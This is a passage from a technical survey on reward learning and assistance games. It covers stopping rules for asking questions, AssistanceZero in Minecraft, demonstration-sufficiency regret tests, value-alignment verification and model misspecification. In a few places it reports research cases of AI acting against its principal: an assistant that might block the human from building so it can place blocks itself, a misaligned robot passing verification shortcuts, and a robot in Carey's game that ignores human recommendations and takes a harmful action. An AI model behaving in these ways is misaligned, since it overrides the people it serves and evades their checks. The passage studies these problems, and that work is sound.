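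Robots that learn rewards by asking questions have used a similar rule. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes a robot that stops when questions become too expensive, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tests such a rule with simulated users in four environments. The robot stopped at close to the best point in all four. However, the test scored the robot on information gain minus cost. Information gain measures how much an answer reduces the robot's uncertainty, whether or not this changes what the robot does. Learning whether θ is 0.1 or 0.2 gives the office robot one full bit of information and no additional reward. A robot that uses information gain may therefore keep asking after the answers have stopped mattering. (Another approach is to stop once the robot is confident enough that its regret is small.)

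### Looking one question ahead

The simplest way to apply the economic rule is to judge each question as if the robot had to act right after the answer. This "myopic analysis" can end the learning phase too early.

Suppose the human in the office is distracted and gives the right answer about paperclips and staples only 80% of the time. After one answer of "staples", the mean of θ falls from 0.5 to 0.45. This is above 4/9, so the robot would still make the mixed batch. The question therefore has no value under the myopic rule, and the robot stops asking if a question has any cost above zero.

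But if the robot asks twice and hears "staples" both times, the mean falls to about 0.426 and 90 staples are worth 51.6. The two answers agree 68% of the time if the errors are independent, so asking twice is worth 1.1. With 0.3 deducted for each question, the net gain would be 0.5. The third question adds only 0.08, but the fourth adds 0.53.

Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, found the same problem when setting up imaging machines. The myopic method almost never measured options with very uncertain values, even when enough measurements would probably have shown one of them to be the best. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that a single measurement is often worth less than the time it takes, even when several measurements would be worthwhile.

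A robot could avoid the problem by considering every possible sequence of questions, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of questions. Tolpin and Shimony propose a compromise called the blinkered scheme. For each option, the robot calculates the value of measuring that option once, twice, three times and so on, and takes the highest. It then makes one measurement and repeats the calculation. In simulations with two options, one of known value, the scheme outperformed the myopic method for most combinations of measurement cost and error.

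Heckerman and colleagues instead rank the tests by net value and check whether the top two together are worth their cost, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is, the system recommends the top-ranked test and then starts again. They also cite a study of congenital heart disease in which myopic analysis did not significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy. Looking only one step ahead is therefore not always a serious mistake, and it matters most when single answers are too weak to change a decision.

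### Why the full game is hard to solve

So far the human has answered questions in a fixed way. In the full game, the human may also teach, so a planner has to find the best policies for both players together. As in the kitchen, the number of policy pairs grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. In the office, the human and the robot have three actions each. With only ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ policies for the human and 3³ for the robot, or about 1.6 million pairs.

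Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with many rounds. In each round, the human sees θ and acts, the robot responds, and both receive a reward. With their algorithms, the human and robot learn separately and, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

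Halving the guarantee's bound on the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about 4 times as many if the human and robot agree in advance on how sequences of human actions translate into robot policies. θ can change from one round to the next, but the changes must not depend on what the players do. The robot also sees the reward after every round, which is evidence that many real robots wouldn't have.

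### AssistanceZero

The 63% limit applies to the hardest cases, and a robot may do much better in a particular game. *AssistanceZero* tests a robot assistant in the video game Minecraft, where it helps a human build a house without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing one of ten types of block or empty space. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the score, and each incorrect change subtracts 1. The researchers avoided the problem of joint planning by training the assistant against a fixed model of the human.

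They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. It failed because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

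The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate the outcomes of different actions, and the assistant learns from the results. With a human model that imitated real players, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and reduced the human's block changes from 200 to 158.

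The choice of human model also mattered. After ten minutes, real players had completed 80% of a house on average. A model that planned for maximum reward had completed 100%, and one that only imitated players had completed 41%. A model that combined imitation and planning came closest to real players, at 75%, so the researchers used it to compare their assistant with two others. One predicted what the human would do next, like a code-completion tool, and the other had extra training on recordings of an expert human assistant.

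| Assistant | House completed | Human's block changes | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order after a practice round. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one example, it had built the walls one block too high, and when the human removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

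A robot that had stopped learning could not have used that correction. But the experiment doesn't measure how much such a robot would lose, because none of the assistants it compared first learned the goal and then acted alone. It mainly shows that a robot can learn while acting in a large game, at least when the goal is a specific, unchanging house.

### Settling the goal in one move

In some games, the robot can learn everything it needs from one human action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a method called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response for finding the best policies in such games. It starts with an expert who ignores the robot and a robot that expects the expert to ignore it. It then derives how a human would teach that robot, and finally how a robot should respond to that teaching.

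In the block-building game, the first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1. Suppose the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.2 and sometimes makes mistakes (its β is 1). A human who wants the second shape can expect to earn 1.76 by placing a block on top, but only 1.32 by placing it at the side, because the robot might then add another block at the side. A human who wants the first shape does better by placing the block at the side. If the human is rational enough, the robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that they want the first shape.

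Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares and the human loses nothing by signalling. Checking these conditions takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal. When they hold, a robot that stops learning after the human's first action loses nothing, provided θ stays the same.

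The office game fails both conditions. The human has three possible actions for infinitely many values of θ, so many values must share an action. Signalling also reduces the human's reward, since a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 by making one of each. Even in the block game, the result requires a very rational human. If the imagined robot makes fewer mistakes, the human has less reason to avoid the ambiguous action, and may need to be exponentially more rational for the signal to stay clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the method by calculation and did not test it with real people.

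### Why a separate learning phase can still be better

A robot with a fixed policy is easier to test before release, because it will follow the same policy afterwards. A robot that keeps learning may act differently in the same situation after each new piece of evidence. In the kitchen, where the human has four possible actions, there are over a million possible sequences of ten human actions. The robot could have a different belief after each sequence, and its developers can test only a small share of these sequences.

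New evidence can also make the robot worse if its model of the human is wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still finding out which options they like. In simulations, a robot that took this into account usually helped. One that assumed the person already knew their preferences and made only random errors could do worse than no robot. A separate learning phase gives developers a chance to notice bad behaviour before the robot acts alone, though it does not correct the model.

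A separate phase also demands less of the human later. In the Minecraft experiments, even with the best assistant, the simulated human had to make 179 block changes, and the assistant learned by watching those changes. A person who wants a robot to work overnight can't provide that kind of evidence. In the office, if θ is fixed and the robot's belief is uniform from 1/3 to 2/3, further learning can add at most 10/3 units per batch on average. If the burden of supervising the robot exceeds that, the human is better off letting it work alone.

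## How to decide that the robot has learned enough to deploy

The economic stopping rule requires a price for every question. Someone about to deploy a robot often wants assurance instead that it will not do much worse than the best possible policy. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before the robot does this alone, the hospital would want an upper bound on how far its policy could fall short of the best one. If the bound is too high, the robot should ask for more demonstrations.

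Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a test. A robot has reached demonstration sufficiency when

P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

The person deploying the robot chooses ε, the largest regret they will accept, and α, how confident the robot must be that its regret is at most ε.

### The regret test

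The robot doesn't know θ, so it can't compute its actual regret, but it can compute what its regret would be for any particular θ. Its belief gives the probability of each θ.

Raw regret is hard to set a threshold for. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the regret ten times larger. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the regret by the amount that a robot acting at random would lose:

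normalised regret = [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)] / [V*(θ) − V(random, θ)]

Here V*(θ) is the value of the best policy for θ, and π is the robot's policy. A normalised regret of 0 means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. The robot finds the α-value-at-risk of normalised regret, which is the level that regret stays at or below with probability α under the robot's belief. If this level is no higher than ε, the robot declares that it has learned enough.

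In the office, a robot that picks one of the three batches at random earns 46.7 on average, whatever θ is. The table shows the test with α = 0.95 for four beliefs, each spread evenly over a range.

| Range of θ | Robot's batch | 95% quantile of regret | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 90 staples | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 50 of each | 9.25 | 0.74 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 90 staples | 4.25 | 1.28 |
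| 4/9 to 1/2 | 50 of each | 0 | 0 |

The robot passes in the top and bottom rows without knowing θ exactly, because its batch is best for every θ it still considers possible.

The middle rows show a weakness of normalising. A robot that believes θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 might ask whether the human prefers paperclips or staples, and hear "staples". This answer reduces its expected regret from 3.3 to 0.8 and more than halves the 95% quantile, yet the normalised score gets worse. When θ is close to ½, even the best batch is worth only 3.3 more than a random choice, so a modest loss is large relative to that difference. In a task where random behaviour is disastrous, normalising instead makes a large loss look small, so a threshold of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in every task. A car that steers at random crashes almost at once, and a policy with a tenth of that loss could still be dangerous.

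### Estimating the quantile from samples

In most problems, the robot can't work out the quantile by hand as in the office. Trinh and colleagues estimate it from samples, in a loop:

1. The human gives a demonstration, and the robot updates its belief.
2. The robot computes the policy to be tested. Trinh and colleagues use the best policy for the most probable reward function, but the test works for any policy.
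3. It draws n reward functions from its belief.
4. For each one, it computes the normalised regret of its policy.
5. It sorts the n results and takes one near the top as an upper bound on the quantile.
6. If the bound is at or below ε, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

Which result should it take in step 5? Taking the one 95% of the way up the list would underestimate the true quantile about half the time, because the sample might contain too few bad cases. To allow for this, the robot looks further up. Let Z_j be the j-th smallest result. The true quantile lies below Z_j if at most j − 1 of the samples fall below the quantile, and each sample does so with probability α. If the samples are independent, then

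P(quantile < Z_j) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to j − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. The robot takes the smallest j for which this probability is at least 0.95.

With the smallest workable sample, j = n, so the bound is the largest result. This bound is too low only if all n samples fall below the 95% quantile, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 0.051 for n = 58 and 0.048 for n = 59, so a robot needs at least 59 samples to bound the 95% quantile with 95% confidence. With 59 samples, a single bad one can make the robot fail the test. With 1,000, the robot can use the 962nd smallest result, which is usually much closer to the true quantile.

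An error of one in j matters when n is 59, though it hardly matters with thousands of samples. The formula that Trinh and colleagues print for j gives 58, but their derivation requires 59. The formula therefore selects the second-largest result, which bounds the quantile with only 80% confidence. The approximation in their appendix gives 59.

The two 95% figures have different meanings. α describes the robot's uncertainty about the human, which only more evidence from the human can reduce. The confidence level describes the error from using a limited number of samples, which more computation can reduce. The calculation also assumes independent samples. The usual sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the possible reward functions in small steps, so neighbouring samples resemble each other, and 59 of them carry less information than 59 independent ones.

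Repeating the test also raises the risk that the robot passes by luck. If the true quantile stays just above ε for ten rounds and the robot draws 59 fresh samples in each, its chance of passing at least once is about 39%. Larger samples make this less serious, because a lucky pass then happens only when the true quantile is very close to ε.

### Results in simulation

Trinh and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. Two of them, a grid with different kinds of terrain and a road with traffic, have a limited number of states. The other two, landing a spacecraft on the moon and guiding a robot smoothly to a goal around a pit of lava, are continuous. The simulated human demonstrated the best action from a random state in the first two environments and the best whole path in the continuous ones.

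The regret test was compared with two simpler stopping rules. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a fixed number of demonstrations. Under the validation rule, the robot sets aside one demonstration out of every few and stops when its policy matches all those set aside.

To measure accuracy, they used the F1 score,

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

where TP counts the times the robot stopped and its true regret was below the threshold, FP the times it stopped too early, and FN the times it failed to stop although its regret was low enough. A perfect rule scores 1.

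In the grid and road environments, the regret test scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule, which can't learn from the demonstrations it sets aside. The convergence rule needed fewer demonstrations than the regret test, by a median of 12%, but was much less accurate, because several demonstrations in a row may carry the same information and a policy can stop changing long before it is good. In the continuous environments, the regret test needed fewer demonstrations than either rule. Its accuracy was significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not the validation rule's, so its main advantage over the validation rule is that it saves the human's time.

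The results changed little when some demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were.

The robot can further reduce the number of demonstrations it needs by choosing where they start. Trinh and colleagues use a rule from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), under which the robot asks for a demonstration from the state where the value-at-risk of its regret is highest. The rule reduced the share of states that the human had to demonstrate by about 13%, without reducing accuracy.

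### Improvement over an existing policy

Sometimes a robot already has a safe but mediocre policy, and the practical question is whether the learned policy is better. For this case, Trinh and colleagues offer another criterion:

improvement = [V(π, θ) − V(baseline, θ)] / V(baseline, θ)

The robot now needs a lower bound, so it uses the 5% quantile of the improvement instead of the 95% quantile of the regret. Suppose the office robot has always made the mixed batch, worth 50, and believes that θ is between 0 and 1/3. With probability 0.95, making ninety staples instead is worth at least 61.5, an improvement of at least 23%. The robot would meet a 20% threshold but not a 40% one.

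In the simulations, F1 scores for this criterion fell from 1.00 at a 20% threshold to 0.95 at 60% in the grid and road environments, and stayed at 0.99 in the continuous ones. In most of the errors, the robot underestimated how well it had learned and kept asking.

The formula only makes sense if the baseline has a positive value. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, the baseline might have a value of −100 and the new policy −50. The new policy is better, but the formula gives an improvement of −50%. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline's value would correct the sign, but the percentage would still depend on where zero lies on the reward scale.

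### Results with real people

Eleven people from a university campus also taught simulated robots on the grid and the road, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. Afterwards, they watched the learned policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their intentions. The regret test used a threshold of 0.3.

| | Regret test | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
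| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Road: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Road: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With eleven participants, the study could have missed a real difference in quality.

The regret test also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated human. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because people chose informative demonstrations, while the simulated human started from random states. But on average, 14% of people's demonstrations on the grid were suboptimal, as were 8% on the road, even though they had written the road's reward function themselves.

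### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

Researchers could bound a robot's regret long before this test existed, but the bounds required an impractical number of demonstrations. These older bounds compare the robot's feature totals with the expert's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy that matches the expert's totals earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. The robot therefore only has to estimate the expert's average totals accurately, instead of learning θ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for any expert.

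Trinh and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations the robot would need in their grid environments, using Abbeel and Ng's bound and a later one by Syed and Schapire. To guarantee a normalised regret of 0.5 with 95% confidence, the robot would need 64,963 demonstrations under Abbeel and Ng's bound and 146,166 under Syed and Schapire's. For a normalised regret of 0.1, it would need 1.6 million and 3.7 million respectively. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a threshold five times lower requires 25 times as many demonstrations.

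Brown and Niekum derived a tighter worst-case bound. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the worst-case reward function puts all its weight on the feature where the robot and the expert differ most. The largest difference in any one feature total is therefore an upper bound on regret, provided that the expert is optimal and the totals are accurate. This bound still covers every reward function, however unlikely the demonstrations make it.

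They instead sampled reward functions from the belief and bounded a quantile of the regret, a method that Trinh and colleagues later built on. In 200 random grid tasks, the bound on the 95% quantile averaged 0.94 after a single demonstration. Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same figure. The sampled bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of the tasks.

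A driving simulation shows more clearly why likelihood matters. Brown and Niekum recorded one demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They then used both kinds of bound to rank three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
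| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranked the only safe policy last. A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so differences in lane use dominate the feature totals. The probabilistic bound ranked the policies correctly, because a driver who didn't care about collisions probably wouldn't have steered around every car.

A probabilistic bound needs fewer demonstrations than a Hoeffding bound, but its guarantee is weaker. The Hoeffding bound holds for every reward function that is a weighted sum of the features. The probabilistic bound depends on the prior and on the model of how the human acts, so it can be wrong even at a high confidence level if either of those is wrong.

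### Reward error and regret

A robot can have a large regret even if the reward function it has learned has a small average error, so checking the average error is not enough to decide whether to deploy the robot.

Consider a grid of 1,000 squares where the robot receives its square's reward at every step. The best square is worth 1. The robot has learned the correct value of every square except one, which is worth 0 but which it estimates at 2. The average error is 0.002 per square, yet the robot goes to the wrong square and stays there, receiving 0 per step instead of 1. Because the robot plans for the highest estimated reward, a single overestimate can determine everything it does. If human demonstrators rarely visit that square, the average error on their data will be below 0.002.

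A limit on the largest error does give a limit on regret. If no reward estimate is wrong by more than e, the estimated total value of any policy is wrong by at most e/(1 − γ). The robot might overestimate its own policy and underestimate the best one by that much, so its regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 200 times the largest error. For the grid, where e is 2, the limit is too high to be useful.

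A robot can also have a large reward error and no regret. If θ is 0.05 and the office robot believes it is 0.4, the robot still makes 90 staples, which is the right batch. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a state where one action is worth 1 and the other is worth either 5 or 7. The second action is better either way, so finding out which value is correct would not improve the robot's policy.

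A robot that chose its questions by information gain about the reward would still ask for a demonstration, so Bajgar and colleagues measure information about regret instead. For every state, they compare the robot's current choice with each alternative action and put the possible loss into one of three classes: zero, smaller than ε(1 − γ), or at least that large. A loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to ε, so a robot whose losses are all smaller will meet the overall threshold. The robot asks for the demonstration that it expects to reveal most about these classes.

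They prove that this procedure eventually produces a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the same condition as demonstration sufficiency with α = 1 − δ. The argument has three steps. If no policy meets the condition yet, there must be a state where the robot's choice has a real chance of being seriously wrong. A noisily rational human would behave differently there depending on whether it is wrong, so a demonstration from that state provides at least some minimum amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep gaining that amount forever. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

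4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and h is a limit on the initial uncertainty about the three classes.

The formula is not a practical estimate. For a grid with 100 squares and four actions, with ε = δ = 0.1, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, it gives about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In experiments on random grids with 100 squares and two possible starting points, a version of the method met the condition with ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 single-action demonstrations. That version gives more weight to states the robot is likely to visit. Without the weighting, the method did about as well as the older value-at-risk rule. On smaller grids where the robot could start anywhere, the value-at-risk rule did about as well as both new methods.

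A robot can fail to learn if it asks for the wrong demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues tested a rule by Kweon and colleagues that has the robot ask for demonstrations where it is least able to predict the human's actions. The test grid contained a "jail" that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so a noisily rational human acts at random. The robot asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful. The methods based on information about reward or regret found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

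### Testing a finished robot

In the methods so far, the robot judges itself during learning. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies how a human can test a robot that someone else has trained. It defines a robot as ε-value aligned if its regret is at most ε from every state, which is stricter than limiting its average regret over starting states.

In the simplest case, the human knows their own reward function and the robot acts optimally for its own. The human only has to check whether the robot's reward function leads to the right actions, without working out the function itself. If θ is 0.2, the human in the office wants 90 staples. They can ask the robot whether it prefers 90 staples or the mixed batch. One question is enough, because the robot prefers the staples only if its own θ is below 4/9, and every such robot also prefers staples to paperclips.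 If θ is 0.5, the human wants the mixed batch and needs two questions to compare it with each of the others.

The general method works in the same way. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w for the robot, the test requires

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every best action a and every worse action b, where Φ(s, a) gives the discounted feature totals that follow from taking a in s and then acting optimally. Many of these conditions follow from others, and a linear program can remove the unnecessary ones. On a small island grid, two questions were enough. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

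The inequality has to be strict. If a robot's reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, including the one the human wants. The robot might do anything, but it would still pass a test that only checked whether the policy the human wants was optimal for it.

Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch which actions the robot takes, because a robot that chose correctly once might choose differently next time. Brown, Schneider and colleagues try several shortcuts, such as testing states where a bad action would have the worst consequences, but a misaligned robot can still pass these tests.

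They also prove that two tests can be enough for an infinite family of environments that share the same states and reward function. The tester must know the reward function, be able to construct any test environment, and see the robot's complete optimal policy in each. Few real testers could meet these conditions, but the result suggests that checking a reward function can be much easier than learning one. Learning takes more questions as the number of states and the required precision increase.

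The main difficulty is that people usually can't write down their reward function, which is why the robot had to learn it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues therefore also build tests from a person's choices between pairs of driving paths. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the person's 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real people's choices, the test was 72% accurate. Such a test is only as good as the preferences it was built from, but a person can answer the questions once and then use the test on any number of robots.

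### A test on fresh data

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a related idea to language models. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is, using people's comparisons of responses. They then divide their prompts into two sets, train the language model on one, and use the other for a single safety test. If the m responses in the test have an average cost c̄ and a standard deviation s, the upper bound on the expected cost is

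c̄ + t · s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above the permitted cost, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer might go back to an earlier one.

Keeping the test data separate avoids the problem of repeated testing. A model trained against a limit many times may meet it by chance on the training prompts, but this gives it no advantage on prompts it has never seen. To make a pass more likely, Chittepu and colleagues also train the language model against a stricter limit.

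However, the bound applies to the cost model's scores, not directly to harm. If the cost model gives a dangerous response a low score, the test counts that response as safe too. The bound also applies only to the average score, so a few very harmful responses can pass if the rest have low enough scores.

### What a pass depends on

Every test here relies on a model of the task and the person, and the robot can't detect an error in that model by applying the test more strictly. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the human describe the world with the same features and that the robot correctly interprets what it sees. The robot also needs a realistic β. When Brown and Niekum had a simulated demonstrator act at random 20% of the time, their bounds were highly accurate for β above 1 and up to 10. With β = 50, the robot treated the mistakes as deliberate, and its bounds were often below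 its true regret. (Collecting more demonstrations does not necessarily correct a wrong model.)

The office test can fail in the same way. If θ is 0.5 and the human makes two staples by mistake, a robot that doesn't allow for mistakes infers that θ is below 1/3. It computes a regret of 0 for 90 staples and passes the test, but its true regret is 5 per batch.

A pass also applies only to the environment in which the robot computed its regret. A robot trained on grass and dirt might pass there while its belief about lava is still the prior. The same robot, with the same belief, could fail the test on a map with lava, because some of its sampled reward functions would make lava terrible. Developers who know where the robot will work should compute its regret for that place.

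More demonstrations in the old environment may not prepare the robot for a new one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which environments to watch an expert in, so that the reward it learns will also be useful elsewhere. Choosing well reduces part of the error, but another part remains however long the learner watches, and only changing which environments are available can reduce it.

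Finally, the tests assume that θ is fixed. Suppose the human in the office has θ = 0.2 when the robot passes, and θ = 0.6 a year later. The robot's 90 staples are now worth 36, while paperclips would be worth 54. Repeating the test on the old demonstrations would still give a regret of 0, so the people responsible for the robot also need to decide how long a pass stays valid.

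## Errors that more learning does not correct

Suppose the human in the office has θ = 0.6 and would like the robot to make paperclips. The wire for paperclips is on the far side of the room, so each paperclip the human makes themselves is worth 0.4 less to them because they have to fetch the wire. Two staples are therefore worth 0.8 to them, one of each 0.6, and two paperclips 0.4. If the human is noisily rational with β = 1, they make two staples 40% of the time, one of each 33%, and two paperclips 27%.

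The robot's model leaves out the walk. A human with θ = 0.4 and no walk would choose in the same proportions as this human, because the probabilities depend only on the differences in value between the options. If the robot starts out treating θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 as equally likely and sees choices in these proportions, it assigns θ = 0.4 a probability of about 0.63 after ten choices and 0.995 after a hundred. It then makes 90 staples, worth 36 to the human, when 90 paperclips would be worth 54. The robot would also pass a regret test, because staples are the best batch at θ = 0.4.

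### Where the belief settles

The walk is an example of misspecification, an error in the robot's model that its belief cannot represent. Statisticians use the word more narrowly. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified if no parameter value reproduces the distribution that the data came from. The office robot's model of the human's choices is correct by that definition, so the choices contain no sign that its conclusion about the reward is wrong.

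A poor prior is usually less serious than a poor model. Jewson notes that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, while more data generally doesn't reduce the effect of a misspecified model. The exception is a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so the probability stays zero. Suppose there is no walk and θ is 0.6, but the designer assumed that nobody prefers paperclips and spread the prior evenly from 0 to ½. As the robot observes more choices, its belief concentrates just below ½, and it settles on the mixed batch, which is worth 50, instead of an option worth 54.

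Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that beliefs behave this way in general. If the prior excludes the truth, the belief concentrates on the allowed values whose predictions are closest to the true distribution. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the office is

Σ P(choice) · log[ P(choice) / P(choice | θ) ]

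where P(choice) is how often the human really makes each choice. The result needs some technical conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples of why. The value that best predicts the human's choices is not necessarily the one that leads to the best batch.

The width of the belief also becomes unreliable. With a correct model and enough data, a range that holds 95% of the robot's belief would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Jewson explains that this no longer holds under misspecification, so a robot that reports 95% confidence in its regret may be right much less often. One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, which widens the belief. With w = ½, the office robot would need 200 choices to become as confident as it was after 100, but it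 would still settle on 0.4.

### Wrong models of human behaviour

The robot can also have the right features but the wrong model of how people act on their preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of such errors. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward the robot infers.

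It often doesn't. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the robot's discount factor for the human is even slightly wrong, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible under any of the standard models of behaviour. To see why, suppose the true reward for moving from state s to state s′ includes an extra term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the state. For a human with discount factor γ, these terms add up to −Φ(s₀) along every path from the starting state s₀. They never affect the human's choices, so behaviour reveals nothing about Φ. With a different discount factor γ′, they add up to

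−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′)[Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …]

A large enough Φ makes the second part outweigh everything else in the reward, however small the difference between γ and γ′. A similar argument applies to errors about the transition probabilities. Both results describe the worst case, which a designer might avoid by ruling out the reward functions that cause it. For the discount factor, these are the ones with a large Φ. Skalse and Abate point out that this helps only if the true reward function is among those that remain.

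An error in β is less serious. If the human is noisily rational, a wrong β only rescales the learned reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But that guarantee covers only the environment where the robot watched the human, and the robot may face different choices. Suppose that in the office without the walk, θ is 0.3 and the human's β is 1, but the robot assumes a β of 5. Because the human often makes paperclips, the robot infers only a weak preference for staples, and its estimate of θ converges on 0.46. It correctly ranks staples above paperclips, but it makes the mixed batch, worth 50, when 90 staples would be worth 63.

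A robot can learn very little if it treats a person who is still learning as an expert. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a human finding their way around a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, each starting with a probability of 4%. When the robot assumed that the human's policy was fixed, it gave the true reward function an average probability barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The earliest demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before data collection. A roughly correct model of how the human learns was often enough. In one set of tests, the robot modeled the human as learning but used the wrong setting for how they learned, and it still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% over most of the range of settings.

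Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a robot that favours simple explanations can't learn both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single set of observations.

### Carey's game

A robot can learn θ perfectly and still act badly if the formula that turns θ into a reward is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a small game. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an action before the robot chooses. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't know that this error is possible.

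A robot with the error values the risky action at 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. If the human gives the best possible recommendations, the outcomes are:

| Reward function | θ | Probability | Robot's action | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | Risky | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | Safe | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 0.05 | Risky | 2 |
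| Sign error | 1 | 0.05 | Risky | −50 |

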